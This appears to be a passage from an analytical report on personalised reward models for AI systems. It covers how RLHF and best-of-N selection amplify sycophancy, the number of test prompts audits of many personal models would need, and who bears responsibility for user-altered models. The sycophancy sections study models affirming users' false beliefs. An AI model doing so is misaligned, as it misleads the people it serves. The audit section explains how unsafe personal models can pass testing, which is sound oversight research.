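A risk ceiling does little about sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is wrong. A safety classifier would not flag a response that tells someone their mistaken calculation is correct. But people often like to hear that they are right, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward such responses.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes the problem worse. They use the formula from the first section, in which training multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose a user states a false belief, and p is the probability that the model agreed with it before training. The change in that probability is

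$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over responses that agree with the user, $m_0$ is the same average over responses that correct the user, and Z is the average over all responses. Agreement therefore increases whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. It hardly changes if the model almost never agreed in the first place, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and they changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

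Shapira and colleagues study reward models in general, but their result suggests personal ones are at greater risk of rewarding agreement with a user's false beliefs. Suppose 10% of people hold a certain false belief. When a user states it, people who share it prefer a response that agrees over one that corrects it in 80% of comparisons, and everyone else does in 30%. In pooled data, the agreeing response wins 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 35% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model scores it 0.62 below the correction. A reward model trained only on a believer's choices scores it 1.39 above the correction.

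If the language model agreed with the belief 20% of the time before training, the pooled reward lowers this rate to 12% at β = 1. The personal reward raises it to 50%. At β = 2, the rates are 7% and 80%. Best-of-N selection, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, has a similar effect. If the reward always favours agreement, choosing the best of eight responses raises the rate from 20% to 83%.

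Pooling helps in this example because most annotators do not share the belief. It helps less if annotators judge answers to their own questions, or if most people make the same mistake.

Flattery also undermines the most basic test of a personal reward model, whether it predicts its holder's choices. If people reliably choose responses that agree with them, a model that scores flattery highly will predict those choices more accurately.

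Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of responses that agree with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. In the example, if all responses of each type have the same reward, the penalty in the believer's reward model must be 1.39, which cancels the full advantage of agreement. A provider could impose this penalty as one of Kirk and colleagues' requirements, but would first have to identify which beliefs are false, which is straightforward for arithmetic but much harder for politics.

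### What an audit would cost

Someone also has to check that the limits work. Suppose an auditor sends a model randomly chosen test prompts and it handles all of them safely. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of n safe answers in a row would be $0.99^n$. This falls below 5% at

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

so 299 clean results, or about 300, give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The test is strict, since a model that fails only once in 1,000 prompts still has a 26% chance of failing at least one of the 300.

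Testing a million separate personal models on 300 prompts each would take 300 million prompts, and some bad models would still pass. If 10,000 of the models failed exactly 1% of the time, about 490 would answer all 300 prompts without an error. To be 95% confident that every model's failure rate was below 1%, the auditor would need nearly 1,700 error-free answers from each model, or about 1.7 billion in total.

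Testing a random sample takes far fewer prompts than testing every model, but it only estimates how common bad models are. If an auditor could tell for certain whether a model was bad, finding no bad ones among about 300 randomly chosen models would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all the models were bad. At 300 prompts per model, that takes 90,000 prompts. But if there were a million models, nearly 10,000 could still be bad, and the audit would not identify any of them. If only 100 were bad, the sample would have a 3% chance of including one. Those 100 could be the most dangerous models, because people who want dangerous answers are rare and have a reason to train their models to give them.

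Sending one prompt to each of 300 models takes even less compute, but it only bounds the average failure rate across models. That average can be below 1% even if thousands of models fail every time.

Sharing components across users reduces the testing needed. Suppose each test pair contains a refusal and a dangerous answer, and every component scores the refusal higher on 300 random pairs. The auditor can then be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such pairs are ranked wrongly by any component. If no weights are negative, users' rankings can differ only where the components disagree, so the same 300 pairs are enough to test a million users' models.

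| Design | Versions to check | Test prompts or pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 1 | 300 |
| Shared components, no negative weights | All users together | 300 |
| Compliance2LoRA, 8 policies | 256 | 76,800 |
| Compliance2LoRA, 20 policies | 1,048,576 | 315 million |
| A million separate models | 1,000,000 | 300 million |

Compliance2LoRA needs only one network, but with 20 policies, checking every combination would take an auditor about as much work as checking a million separate models. Testing fewer combinations is reasonable if the policies act independently, and Pathmanathan and Huang provide some evidence that they do. When they turned off pairs of policies that had never been off together in training, the model reasoned much less about both.

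The savings from shared components apply to ranking responses. A language model that writes its own responses may still behave differently for each user, and its memory can affect that behavior as much as its weights do. An audit of GPT-4o without memory would have found the 14.5% rate reported in PS-Bench, about half the rate with the least safe memory system. The auditor would have to test the model with a range of realistic histories, including those of people who depend on it emotionally, because a test set that represents the average user could miss the people for whom the model is least safe.

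### Responsibility for an altered model

Kirk and colleagues assign each limit to someone as a policy proposal, not as an account of legal duties. The laws they discuss restrict content, such as child abuse material and incitement to genocide, but who is responsible when a model altered by a user produces that content depends on how each country's statutes treat developers, app companies and users.

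How well providers, deployers and users can prevent harm also depends on the kind of change made to the system. A CAPTURE user can change only the memory, so a provider that runs the system still controls the safety limits. With Compliance2LoRA, the deployer decides which policies apply, and a record of those settings would show who turned a policy off. A private adapter changes the model's behaviour on a device that the provider cannot inspect. If the law also held providers responsible for that behaviour, they would have good reason to forbid private adapters, but holding only users responsible would give the duty to prevent harm to people who mostly cannot test a model.
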